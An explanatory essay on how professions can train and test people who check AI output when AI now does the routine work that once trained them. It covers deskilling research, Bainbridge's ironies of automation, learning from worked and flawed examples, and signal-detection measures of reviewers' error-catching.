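# Training future expert checkers when AI performs the work trainees learn from

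## What is the problem, and why does it arise now?

Doctors, lawyers and programmers learn much of their trade after university, by doing large amounts of ordinary work under someone more experienced. AI systems now do a growing part of that work, and employers rely on experienced people as checkers, whose job is to find and correct errors in the systems' output. Today's checkers mostly learned before AI arrived. It is unclear how their successors will learn if they no longer do the work that made today's checkers competent.

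Suppose a first-year lawyer is checking an AI system's one-page summaries of forty shop leases, because a client wants to buy the company that rents the shops. In one summary, the entry under "change of control" is "none", meaning that the landlord has no right to object if the tenant company gets a new owner. She searches the lease for "change of control", finds nothing and approves the summary. The entry is wrong, because clause 14 forbids the tenant to transfer the lease without the landlord's consent, and a definition twenty pages earlier counts a sale of most of the tenant's shares as a transfer. A lawyer who had read a few hundred leases would probably have gone to that definition first. The first-year lawyer has never read a lease from beginning to end, because the firm was already using AI to summarise them when she arrived.

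The invented case reflects a real change in the work. In Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (2026), Paul Saunders, who heads strategy and innovation at the Canadian law firm Stewart McKelvey, recalls learning contract law by working through leases line by line for due diligence, the inspection of a company's papers before a deal. A junior with an AI tool can now summarise in minutes what once took days to read. Saunders calls the resulting gap the "AI training conundrum".

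### The argument in four steps

The worry is that when AI does routine work, the supply of people who can check it may run out as today's experts retire. Routine work means the common and mostly straightforward cases that seniors usually hand to trainees. Employers keep people to catch the AI's errors, but those people learned to catch errors by doing routine work themselves.

Some designers already plan for AI to do work that trainees learn from. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) proposes an "AI Resident", a program that prepares packages of low-risk, rule-bound work for a clinician to review. Human residents are qualified doctors in supervised specialist training, and a good part of their job is also preparing work for a senior doctor to review. The senior doctor's work changes too. *How AI is redefining the role of critical thinking in medical education* (DHInsights,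 2026) describes physicians who spend less time producing answers and need to spend more time evaluating them.

The problem depends mostly on the claim that checkers learned by doing routine work and could not have learned otherwise. If people can learn to find the fault in a lease summary without having read many leases, the retirement of today's experts is an ordinary staffing matter. If they can't, the shortage will build slowly and be hard to notice, because the people who now check AI output trained before it existed, and their performance reveals little about how their successors will do. The turnover in American medicine cannot be far off, since nearly a quarter of practising physicians are over 65, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *‘Test everyone or no one’*.

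The word "competence" is too coarse here because it covers three different abilities: doing the work with AI, doing it without AI, and finding errors in AI output. A person may have one and lack another. The first-year lawyer, for example, can produce forty summaries in a morning with the AI system and might manage a passable one in a week without it, but neither ability helped her see what was wrong with the page in front of her.

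### An older version of the problem

Engineers faced this problem long before AI could draft a contract. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that automation leaves the human operator with two jobs, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. She wrote mainly about process plant control rooms, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Both jobs depend on skills that the operator has stopped using.

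In her example of taking over, an experienced operator who has to move a process to a new level makes very few adjustments, and the output goes there smoothly. A novice overshoots, and the output swings around the target. This physical skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching the automatic controls may handle the plant like a novice. This will also happen at a bad moment, because people take over only when something has already gone wrong.

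Diagnosis suffers for a related reason. People recall knowledge easily when they use it often, and Bainbridge held that working knowledge of a plant develops only through use, with feedback on whether it was right. Trainees taught theory in a classroom without practical exercises would understand little of it and remember less. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day. In the remark most relevant to today's professions, she therefore described the plants as "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later generations of operators to have.

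She also thought that watching was hard. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also odd for a designer to install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well.

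The parallel with lawyers and doctors is imperfect. Bainbridge was thinking largely of people who have seconds or minutes to act, and she considered people impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. The first-year lawyer had time to read the whole lease. But a plant in trouble will often set off an alarm, while a wrong "none" in a tidy table looks exactly like a right one. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and AI-written text seldom does. The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding tools. These models sometimes produce wrong or invented results, so the usual advice is to have a person check them, and that person faces the same problem as Bainbridge's operator.

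If Bainbridge is right, better AI could make the problem worse. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators get practice from dealing with alarms, and those whose plant almost never fails get none. She also expected people to stay involved however good the machines became, partly because some tasks are not worth the cost of automating and partly because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human in them. AI could still become so reliable that people stop checking it altogether, but medicine and law have not reached that point in late 2026. Doctors and lawyers still answer for the work that goes out under their names.

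### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning it wrong

Bainbridge's paper contains both the expert who grows rusty and the newcomer who never learns. Medical educators now use separate names for these and have added a third danger. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published a clear set of definitions in a review article: Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, describe deskilling as the loss of previously acquired skills, never-skilling as the failure to develop essential competencies, and mis-skilling as the reinforcement of incorrect behaviour through AI errors or bias. (Bainbridge had used "deskilled" of a job that automation had cut down to monitoring. In the medical literature the word mostly refers to the person.)

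The lease shows how the three differ. Suppose a partner at the firm read leases for ten years and used to turn straight to the definition of "transfer". She has since read only AI summaries and no longer thinks to look there, which is deskilling. The first-year lawyer never had the habit, which is never-skilling. A colleague of hers has seen the AI system enter "none" for dozens of leases like this one and has concluded that a sale of shares does not need the landlord's consent. He is mis-skilled, and may be the most dangerous reviewer of the three, because he would confidently approve the wrong summary and might introduce the same error into a correct one.

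The distinction matters because the losses need different remedies. A rusty expert may recover simply by going back to work, but a trainee who never acquired the skill has no earlier level to return to. In *Physician Learning and Forgetting*, Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab (2026) studied US military doctors returning from deployment, an interruption unrelated to AI. Readmissions among surgeons' patients rose by 48% in the first two months after the surgeon came back, and the surgeons regained their earlier level within six months of resuming practice. Obstetricians took longer to recover, and their caesarean rates remained elevated for up to nine months, which the economists interpreted as a deeper change in clinical judgment. Deployment affects more than how often a surgeon operates, so disuse may not explain the whole rise in readmissions. But the economists also estimated that doubling a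 surgeon's recent volume of procedures cuts readmissions by 17%, which fits the idea that practice maintains skill.

Rachael Bedard, a physician who teaches residents, draws the same contrast from her own practice in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026). She is confident that she has mastered what doctors do, uses AI all the time to keep up with changing facts, and fears for students who start without that mastery. The line between expert and novice is less clear than this suggests, though. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that clinicians with long general experience may meet conditions for which they have only a weak mental pattern, and that anyone at any stage can absorb an AI system's error by failing to check its output.

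### How juniors learned, and how much of the work AI now does

Before AI, a resident admitted patients, took their histories, read the old records, wrote the note and proposed a diagnosis and a plan. A senior doctor then heard the case and corrected the resident's work. Residents repeated this hundreds of times, mostly with common illnesses. In *Episode 70* of a newsletter on medicine and AI, Hanna asks how a resident will learn the basics of clinical reasoning if a tool writes the note and summarises the chart from the first day.

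AI has spread quickly through medicine. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of the 1,692 physicians surveyed in January and February reported using AI professionally, double the share in 2023. By November more than half of US physicians were using it daily, according to a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, reported in Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026). Use of OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions, has grown fastest. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that it had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. An American residency in internal medicine lasts three years, so a doctor who began one in the summer of 2023, when almost nobody used OpenEvidence, finished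 it when much of the profession did.

Residents use AI too, though there is less data on them. Europa Press' *Una encuesta a 30 MIR revela que el 97% ha utilizado la IA* (2026) reported a communications firm's survey of thirty Spanish residents, in which 97% had used AI to support decisions about real patients. The sample is too small to be strong evidence. In the United States, internal medicine residency directors describe formal teaching about AI as uneven while residents take up the tools informally, according to *US Medical Residencies Are Flying Blind on AI Training, National Survey* (2026).

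All of these figures count users or questions. They don't measure the share of a resident's work that AI now does, which can be small even when many doctors use AI. A doctor who asks OpenEvidence about a dose is using it in place of a textbook, whereas software that writes a hospital's admission notes does work that residents learn from. The American Medical Association found that most current use is for documentation and summaries, which overlap most with residents' work. Of OpenEvidence queries, 51.9% concern clinical decisions, mainly treatment, and 13.9% concern diagnosis. Doctors often ask about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably less able to check the answer.

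Junior lawyers followed a similar route. In the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The training crisis* (2026), Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins say judgment comes from drafting hundreds of clauses, sitting in on dozens of negotiations, and having a senior partner tear the work apart and explain why. Ching, a scholar of legal education, notes that most solicitors in England and Wales qualified without a degree until university entrance grew in the 1960s, and that the profession continued to rely on supervised work for training before qualification. The entry-level tasks that built judgment were largely research and writing, which Thomson Reuters identifies as the tasks AI is automating. Slaw reports that Matthew Peters of McCarthy Tétrault, another Canadian firm, describes lawyers as regularly stunned by how fast AI does work that used to take hours. These accounts come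 from people who know firms well, but they don't quantify AI's share of an associate's day.

Roberts and Wilkins observe that people learn to use AI well in weeks or months of deliberate practice, whereas legal judgment takes years or decades to develop. A junior lawyer can therefore look productive long before they can tell a good draft from a bad one.

Software developers used to start with small jobs, such as fixing a reported bug, writing a test, or making a minor change to existing code. A senior developer read each change before it went into the product and sent it back with comments, a practice called code review. Coding agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks with several steps, can now do many of these small jobs from a written description. New developers who work with agents start by reviewing code they didn't write, which used to be the senior developer's job.

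In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about loss of skill, and the concern was stronger among those with less than ten years in practice. Concern is weak evidence of actual loss, however. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* (Natali et al., 2025) reviewed the field and found no systematic evidence on how, when and for whom deskilling occurs.

### Three proposed remedies

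In 1983, Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift. If managers dismissed that idea, they would have to provide practice on a simulator. The professions now use versions of both remedies.

Simulation means practice on constructed or archived cases, where the trainer knows the correct answer and a mistake harms no one. The first-year lawyer might practice on old leases with summaries that contain known errors.

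AI-off practice is scheduled work, real or realistic, that people do without AI to build or keep a skill. It developed from the hands-on period. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, want hospitals to schedule sessions without any digital aids and to accept some inefficiency in them as part of learning. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws on aviation, describes a stricter version in which trainees might have no access to AI in clinical care until they reach basic competence.

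A redesigned apprenticeship keeps AI in the trainee's daily work and changes the training around it. For example, the trainee might have to record an answer before seeing the AI's, then defend any difference to a senior. Abdulnour and colleagues give much of this work to the supervising doctor, who would have to teach critical thinking explicitly, assess it, and demonstrate it.

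## What did routine work teach, and must a checker have done it?

Simulation, practice without AI and a redesigned apprenticeship all have to replace what trainees used to get from routine cases. Much of it was knowledge nobody set out to teach, so a profession could lose it without noticing.

### What ordinary cases leave behind

In *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, Nguyen cites a study of 42.6 million visits to American emergency departments for chest pain. Only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, and more than half had causes outside the heart. At that rate, a resident who sees two hundred such patients will meet about ten with the syndrome. The other 190 are useful too, because seeing how varied less dangerous chest pain is makes the serious cases easier to notice. That variety is harder to learn from a textbook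 than the 5.1% rate is.

Checkers also need a sense of what is normal so that they know what to leave alone. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, including reviews written by AI. One AI review objected that a health study relied on a coarse climate model. The expert assessing the review agreed that the concern was technically valid but said it applied to almost every study of that kind. A newcomer would have struggled to dismiss the objection, since nothing in it was false.

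Trainees also remember their own mistakes if someone corrected them. Zhang and Fiorella, in *An integrated model of learning from errors*, divide this learning into two phases. Making the error brings related knowledge to mind, and correcting it makes learners explain to themselves where they went wrong. UMPI's *Improve Learning*, a note for teachers from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, describes an experiment by Qiang, Ma and Li (2025) in which some students invented plausible errors about a lesson and then corrected them. A week later, these students scored 0.51 standard deviations (a measure of the spread of scores) above students who had written down what they remembered, and 1.00 above students who had reread and underlined. But people who get a test question wrong and receive no feedback rarely get it right on a retest, according to Metcalfe and colleagues (2024).

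Some of what experienced people know is hard for them to put into words. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but could not at first say how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and identified a set of signs, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* (Cline, 2026) describes similar knowledge in law, using the term "doctrinal geography" for the map of how cases relate to one another that an experienced litigator builds over years of following citations from one judgment to the next.

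Such knowledge can be taught. After confirming the signs with nurses at another hospital, the researchers turned them into a course for new nurses, and the course spread widely. But they could do this only because some nurses already had the knowledge. A profession that wants to write down what its experts notice has to do so before they retire.

### Which practice taught something

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about professional intuition but mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how badly it can fail, and Klein had spent much of his studying fire commanders whose intuition worked. Both accepted that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a person matches something in the situation to a pattern in memory and recalls the answer. This requires a setting regular enough to contain reliable signs, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn them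 through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Medicine and firefighting are fairly regular in this sense, but the future price of a single share is not, so years of picking shares produce confidence without skill. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. A profession can include both regular and irregular tasks. Auditors judge hard figures such as unpaid invoices well, but may do much less well with signs of fraud.

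In the psychologist Anders Ericsson's account of deliberate practice, as summarized in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026), expertise requires focused, repeated work on tasks at the edge of a person's current ability, with feedback and gradual refinement. Hours of work contribute little without these conditions.

Together these ideas roughly separate routine work that teaches from routine work that doesn't. Leases are fairly regular documents, so a trainee who summarised her first fifty and got each summary back with a partner's corrections was learning. If the three-hundredth lease came from the same template as the previous thirty and nobody read her summary, she was probably just working. A resident who commits to a diagnosis in the morning and hears the senior doctor's view by lunch is learning, but one who retypes laboratory results is not. Thomson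 Reuters describes some junior work as busy work that "pretends to be training". The company sells AI tools to law firms, so it has an interest in saying this, but it is right about some of the work.

The useful and useless parts of routine work often come in the same task. Reading forty leases is dull because most of them are ordinary, but it is also how a lawyer learns what an ordinary lease looks like. It is unclear how many leases a trainee must read. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need 10,000 hours of practice, but they point out that a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. Professions set their caseloads by how much work there was, so the traditional number of cases doesn't show how many a trainee needs.

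### The bootstrapping argument

Even if routine work taught all this, a checker might have been able to learn it some other way. Cline, a lawyer who has been general counsel at four technology companies, argues that this is unlikely. The argument runs as follows:

1. Reviewing a legal document critically takes expertise. The reviewer has to notice that a memorandum omits a decision that binds the court, or slightly misdescribes what a court held.
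2. Drafting is what builds that expertise. Experienced lawyers spot such errors because they once made them and someone corrected them. Reading forty good motions does not teach what writing forty does.
3. A junior who starts from an AI draft reviews from the outset and doesn't draft.
4. She therefore never acquires the expertise that reviewing takes.

Cline calls this a bootstrapping problem and concludes that a competent AI draft is worse for learning than no draft. Cline also cites an experiment in which AI improved the work of the weakest law students most, which would make it harder to see who is falling behind. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) extends the argument to junior traders and clinicians, who would eventually lose the mental framework they need to evaluate AI output.

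The premise that reviewing takes expertise is sound. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a rapid review of the skills researchers need when they work with AI, found that the literature mentions subject expertise and oversight of AI output more often than any other competency, because people who don't know the subject can't see subtle errors. That finding doesn't show how people have to acquire the expertise. Cline's conclusion depends on drafting being the only practical way, and the support for that is weaker.

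Kirschner, Sweller and Clark's well-known article *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006) mainly argues that novices learn badly when they have to find solutions for themselves and should be shown how to do the work. Cline cites it as a caution against making learning too easy. He then says that the effort of "unguided exploration" is part of the knowledge a lawyer gains, which is nearly the opposite of what the article argues.

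The orthopaedic surgeons Vaishya and Vaish worry that a resident could become highly proficient at verifying an AI system's treatment plan but never learn to produce one. Cline's associate, by contrast, can't verify either. If the surgeons' resident is possible, people can learn to review work without learning to produce it, and the loss shows up only when the AI system is unavailable or has no good answer. An unaided test, in which a person does the work without AI, would reveal the resident's weakness, but revealing the associate's would take an error-catching test, which measures whether a person finds the faults in a piece of work.

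### People who judge what they could not make

Editors improve novels they could not have written, and scientific referees find flaws in experiments they could not have run. Kahneman and Klein give two examples of people recognising a right answer they could not easily have found. Great chess players see patterns that other grandmasters miss, yet weaker players can recognise that the idea is right when someone leads them through it. Few people can quickly think of the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" once they hear it.

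These cases show that checkers don't have to be able to produce the very work they check, but checkers may still need to have produced something like it. Most referees have run their own experiments, had papers rejected and learned why. An editor who has never written a novel has usually read many manuscripts and seen which changes improved them.

Recognising a right answer is also easier than noticing a wrong one. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at some less selective ones. The students knew enough arithmetic to find the error, but nothing prompted them to look for it.

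Beginners may be better at looking than this suggests. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior software developers' own accounts of their work, the juniors decided whether to use AI according to whether they could check the result. They appeared to have developed this habit independently, and they were cautious because mistakes had worse consequences for them than for senior colleagues. But their caution mainly protects them from errors they suspect. It can't help with an error in work they wrongly believe they can check.

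### Producing against reviewing in experiments

For forty years, education researchers have compared solving problems with studying solutions. Kirschner and colleagues describe 1985 experiments by Sweller and Cooper in which algebra students learned more from studying worked examples (problems with every step of the solution shown) than from solving equivalent problems. The explanation is that people can hold only a few new items in mind at once. Searching for a solution uses up a novice's capacity, so the novice may reach the answer having learned almost nothing about how such problems work.

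*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies and found that studying worked examples had an average benefit of 0.48 SD. This seriously challenges the view that people learn only by constructing solutions themselves. But the advantage shrinks as learners improve and eventually reverses, so people who already know the basics learn more by solving problems. A first-year lawyer has been to law school, so she is not a complete novice. A law firm can't work out from the mathematics experiments when she has read enough good leases and should start drafting.

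Trainees in the professions seldom worked without guidance. A junior lawyer usually adapts an earlier document, and a senior lawyer marks up the result. Van Gog, Paas and colleagues agreed with Kirschner and colleagues that novices need guidance, but replied that learning through problems can include it. Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) answered that making learners find a solution always gives them less guidance than showing it to them. Both sides' arguments are compatible with having trainees first study good work with explanations and then produce their own under supervision. Kirschner and colleagues also describe an experiment that supports guided drafting. Law students given a worksheet setting out the stages of the task prepared more coherent and accurate cases than students who had to work out the procedure alone.

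People can also learn by reviewing others' work. In *Learning by Reviewing* (2011), Cho and MacArthur randomly assigned 61 undergraduates to three groups. One group rated and commented on fellow students' papers, another read the same papers without commenting, and the third did neither. Everyone then wrote a paper of the same type on a new topic. The reviewers wrote the best papers, and those whose comments identified problems and suggested solutions tended to do better. Patchan and Schunn (2015) suggest that the students who only read may not have been reading to learn. If so, a trainee may gain little from skimming and approving AI drafts, but a good deal from writing out what is wrong with them and how to fix it.

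That fits the psychologist Michelene Chi's theory of learning better than Cline's own use of the theory does. Chi ranks learning activities by how much the learner generates, and Cline places drafting above reviewing on that basis. But Wu and Schunn (2023) applied the theory to peer feedback and classed giving explanations and suggestions as "constructive", so reviewing can be constructive too.

Cho and MacArthur had no group that spent the same time writing, however, so their experiment can't show that reviewing teaches as much as drafting. Wu and Schunn (2021) also describe the experiment's conditions as somewhat artificial. Programming offers a closer comparison. In a Parsons problem, the learner puts the shuffled lines of a working program in order. *Multi-Institutional Multi-National Studies of Parsons Problems* reports evidence that students usually finish these problems faster than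 they can write the code from scratch, and learn as much. Some versions include extra lines containing common mistakes, which may help students learn to recognise them.

Deliberately studying flawed work has produced small average gains. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, combined 42 papers that compared examples containing errors with correct examples or problem-solving. The average benefit was 0.136 standard deviations, though it was larger when students explained the errors or received an explanation. Barbieri and colleagues found that correct examples alone worked better than sets that included incorrect ones, and that examples helped less when students were asked to explain them. The two results on explanation conflict, possibly because errors need explaining more than correct solutions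 do.

These experiments have a more basic limitation for deciding who can check AI output, because they mostly tested whether people could afterwards solve the equation, write the paper or complete the program, while Cline's claim is about whether people can find faults. To test that claim properly, researchers would have to give some trainees months of drafting and others months of reviewing, with equally good correction, and then give both groups the same error-catching test.

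### Why AI errors are hard to see

A senior lawyer reading a novice's draft gets many hints about where to look for mistakes. A novice who has misunderstood a definition has often also used the wrong term elsewhere or written a clumsy sentence where she was unsure, and she may even have left a note in the margin. AI drafts give fewer such hints because the writing is usually just as good where the reasoning is bad. Cline calls the clean formatting, dense citations and lack of hedging in AI output "implicit confidence", which is there whether or not the analysis is right. Vaishya and Vaish write that readers put less effort into thinking of an alternative when a recommendation is fluent and coherent.

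Kahneman and Klein argue that people tend to be confident in a judgment when the information behind it is consistent, even if the information is poor. This suggests why readers find an AI summary persuasive when all its entries agree, although the entries may agree only because they all rest on one misreading.

Consider an invented example from software. A developer asks an AI system for a function that charges a customer's card and tries again if the payment company doesn't respond. The AI system writes this:

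```
def charge(customer, amount):
    for attempt in range(3):
        key = new_unique_key()
        try:
            return provider.charge(customer, amount, key)
        except Timeout:
            wait(2 ** attempt)
    raise PaymentFailed
```

The function makes up to three attempts and waits a little longer after each failure. It sends a unique key with each request so that the payment company can recognise a repeated request and avoid charging twice. All of this is good practice, but the function creates a new key for every attempt, so the payment company treats each one as a new purchase. If the first payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the customer pays twice. Moving the line that creates the key above the line that begins the loop fixes this.

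To see the fault and judge its importance, a reviewer has to know that:

- a timeout means that no answer arrived, and the payment may still have succeeded;
- the key works only if it stays the same when the request is repeated;
- tests usually replace the payment company with a stand-in that accepts or refuses at once, so the function can pass them all;
- confirmations do get lost in real systems, and another part of this system may or may not refund duplicate charges.

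A novice who didn't know about duplicate charges would probably have left the key out, and a senior developer would have noticed it was missing. Here the key is present, which suggests that whoever wrote the function had thought about the problem. A reviewer using a checklist of good practices would look for a key, find one and move on.

A person can learn all four facts without having written payment code. A colleague could explain the first two in five minutes, and a reviewer who was told to look for double charges would probably find this one by tracing what the function does when a confirmation is lost. It is harder to think of double charges without being told. A developer who once caused some, and spent a weekend refunding customers, will think of them whenever she sees a payment repeated. Someone who has studied several explained cases might too.

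Making one's own mistakes is limited as training for checkers, because people tend to repeat the same few. One student who worked with deliberately faulty AI code for *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) valued seeing bugs other than "the ones you are always making yourself". Even a firm's best drafter may never have made the kind of mistake that an AI system makes most often.

### What a checker needs to have done

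Checkers don't have to be able to produce the work themselves, as editors and referees show. The claim that they must once have produced work of the same kind remains unproven. It may be true for some errors, and Qiang, Ma and Li's result gives some reason to think that making and correcting errors leaves a stronger memory than reading does. But nurses learned from a course some of what their colleagues had learned at the bedside, and students can learn a lot from work they didn't produce.

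A narrower version of Cline's argument still holds. Checkers need to have committed to many judgments and found out whether each was right. Supervised drafting gave trainees this experience almost by accident, because a draft requires many judgments and a senior corrects them within days. Reviewing could do the same if trainees had to write down what was wrong and someone who knew the answer told them what they had missed.

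In the ordinary job of checking AI output, a first-year lawyer who approves a lease summary commits herself to very little, and she will learn that she was wrong only if the landlord objects, perhaps years later. Most of the summaries she approves are correct, so she comes to believe that she is good at checking. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, she could do this for a decade and become more confident without becoming more skilled.

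## How can one tell whether a trainee can catch AI errors?

A firm that relies on a first-year lawyer to check lease summaries needs to find out how well she does it. It could review the work she produces with AI, or give her an unaided test or an error-catching test. These methods can produce different results for the same person.

Work done with AI is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is weak evidence of whether a trainee can catch errors. Suppose the AI system gets 99 summaries in 100 right. A trainee who approves everything unread will hand in work that is 99% correct, compared with 100% for one who finds every error. A partner who samples a few summaries from each will probably see no difference. AI can also hide the gap in skill between junior and senior people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites an experiment in which junior patent lawyers matched seniors while they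 had AI but showed no average gain in a later task without it.

Asking trainees how sure they are doesn't help much. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong with no sign of it on the screen. Participants were often highly confident while missing these silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

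An unaided test shows whether the trainee knows the subject, which is a large part of what a checker needs. But it tests her on producing an answer from scratch, while a checker has to judge a finished one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI recommendation changes how much evidence a person wants before accepting a conclusion. Someone who would have reasoned correctly alone may therefore accept a wrong answer from an AI. An unaided test can also underrate people who, like editors, judge work better than they produce it.

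One can measure a trainee's ability to catch AI errors directly by planting errors in an AI's work and seeing which ones the trainee catches. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including wrong ones that the researchers had planted. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two.

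### Catching errors without flagging everything

The 10% in that result matters as much as the 44%, since anyone can catch every error by flagging every output. Psychologists handle this problem with signal detection theory, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies to people who monitor AI systems. The theory starts from the hit rate, which is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs that she flags.

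Suppose every output makes a reviewer suspicious to some degree. Faulty outputs make her more suspicious on average, but some sound outputs seem more suspicious than some faulty ones. Her sensitivity, d', is the difference between her average suspicion of faulty outputs and of sound ones, measured in standard deviations. Her decision threshold is the level of suspicion at which she flags an output. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors and raises more false alarms, but she doesn't get better at telling faulty work from sound work.

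The formula for sensitivity is:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(80%) is 0.842 because 80% of the curve lies below a point 0.842 standard deviations above its centre. The formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for faulty and sound outputs, which is a simplification. Two invented reviewers show what it adds:

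| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.842 | 0.253 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.282 | −2.054 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.12 | 2.31 |
| Errors caught in 1,000 outputs, 10 of them faulty | 8 | 6 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 99 | about 20 |

Reviewer A catches more errors, but B is slightly better at telling errors from correct work and catches fewer only because B flags less readily. If B flagged readily enough to raise false alarms 10% of the time, as A does, B would catch about 85% of the errors. So B may need only an instruction to be more careful, whereas a reviewer who can't tell errors from correct work well needs to learn how.

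Until B changes, a firm should choose between the two based on how much harm a missed error could do. A finds two more errors per thousand outputs but makes about 79 more needless checks. Those extra checks are worthwhile if a missed clause could ruin the purchase of a company, but excessive if the worst outcome is having to correct an invoice. By the same formula, the *EduPanel* experts had a sensitivity of about 1.1, well below either reviewer's.

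### Why ordinary work is a poor test

These rates are hard to calculate from ordinary work, partly because errors may be rare. If 1% of AI outputs contain an error, a thousand outputs hold only about ten. A trainee who catches seven of ten has an apparent hit rate of 70%, but the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A firm also wouldn't know that there were ten errors unless a better checker had rechecked all thousand outputs, which would make the trainee's check largely unnecessary.

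Seeded errors, known faults planted in the material under review, solve both problems. The tester knows where they are and can plant as many as the measurement needs. If a trainee catches 70 of 100 planted errors, that narrows the range for their true catch rate to about 60% to 79%. Without planted errors, the trainee would have to review some 10,000 outputs to encounter 100 natural ones. The tester can also measure the false-alarm rate on the unaltered outputs, provided someone has confirmed they are free of errors.

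People search differently when errors are common, so planting a hundred errors in two hundred summaries would save time but change the result.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People searching for a target are more likely to miss it when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a well-known experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

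Rarity seems mostly to raise people's threshold for reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by 1.80 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Small studies reported the largest shifts, so the true average may be lower. For example, suppose Reviewer A moves from a test full of errors to live work where they are rare, and her false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 2%. If her sensitivity stays the same, her hit rate falls from 80% to about 53%, so she now misses nearly half the errors.

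In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation. They tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. The two explanations may be partly compatible, since a person who isn't paying attention will probably say that nothing is wrong, which lowers both hits and false alarms.

Experience does not clearly protect people from the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Adding reviewers can also fail to help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed 51.1% of targets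 on average when 10% of the items were targets. Pooling more people's judgments usually reduces errors, but it did not here, because the majority is wrong when most individuals miss a target.

Trainees need feedback to learn, but it may also make them less inclined to flag errors. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift away from reporting targets in studies that told people after every answer whether they had been right. Their explanation is that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The same might happen to trainees who are told whether each AI output was correct, if most of the outputs are.

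Nearly all of this research concerns images such as X-rays, and the rarity of errors may affect people differently when they read text such as a lease summary. Still, a firm that tests its trainees on material full of errors should not expect the same hit rate in live work, where errors are rarer. It can keep the planted errors rare, or report sensitivity (how well trainees distinguish errors from correct material), which the image studies suggest will change less.

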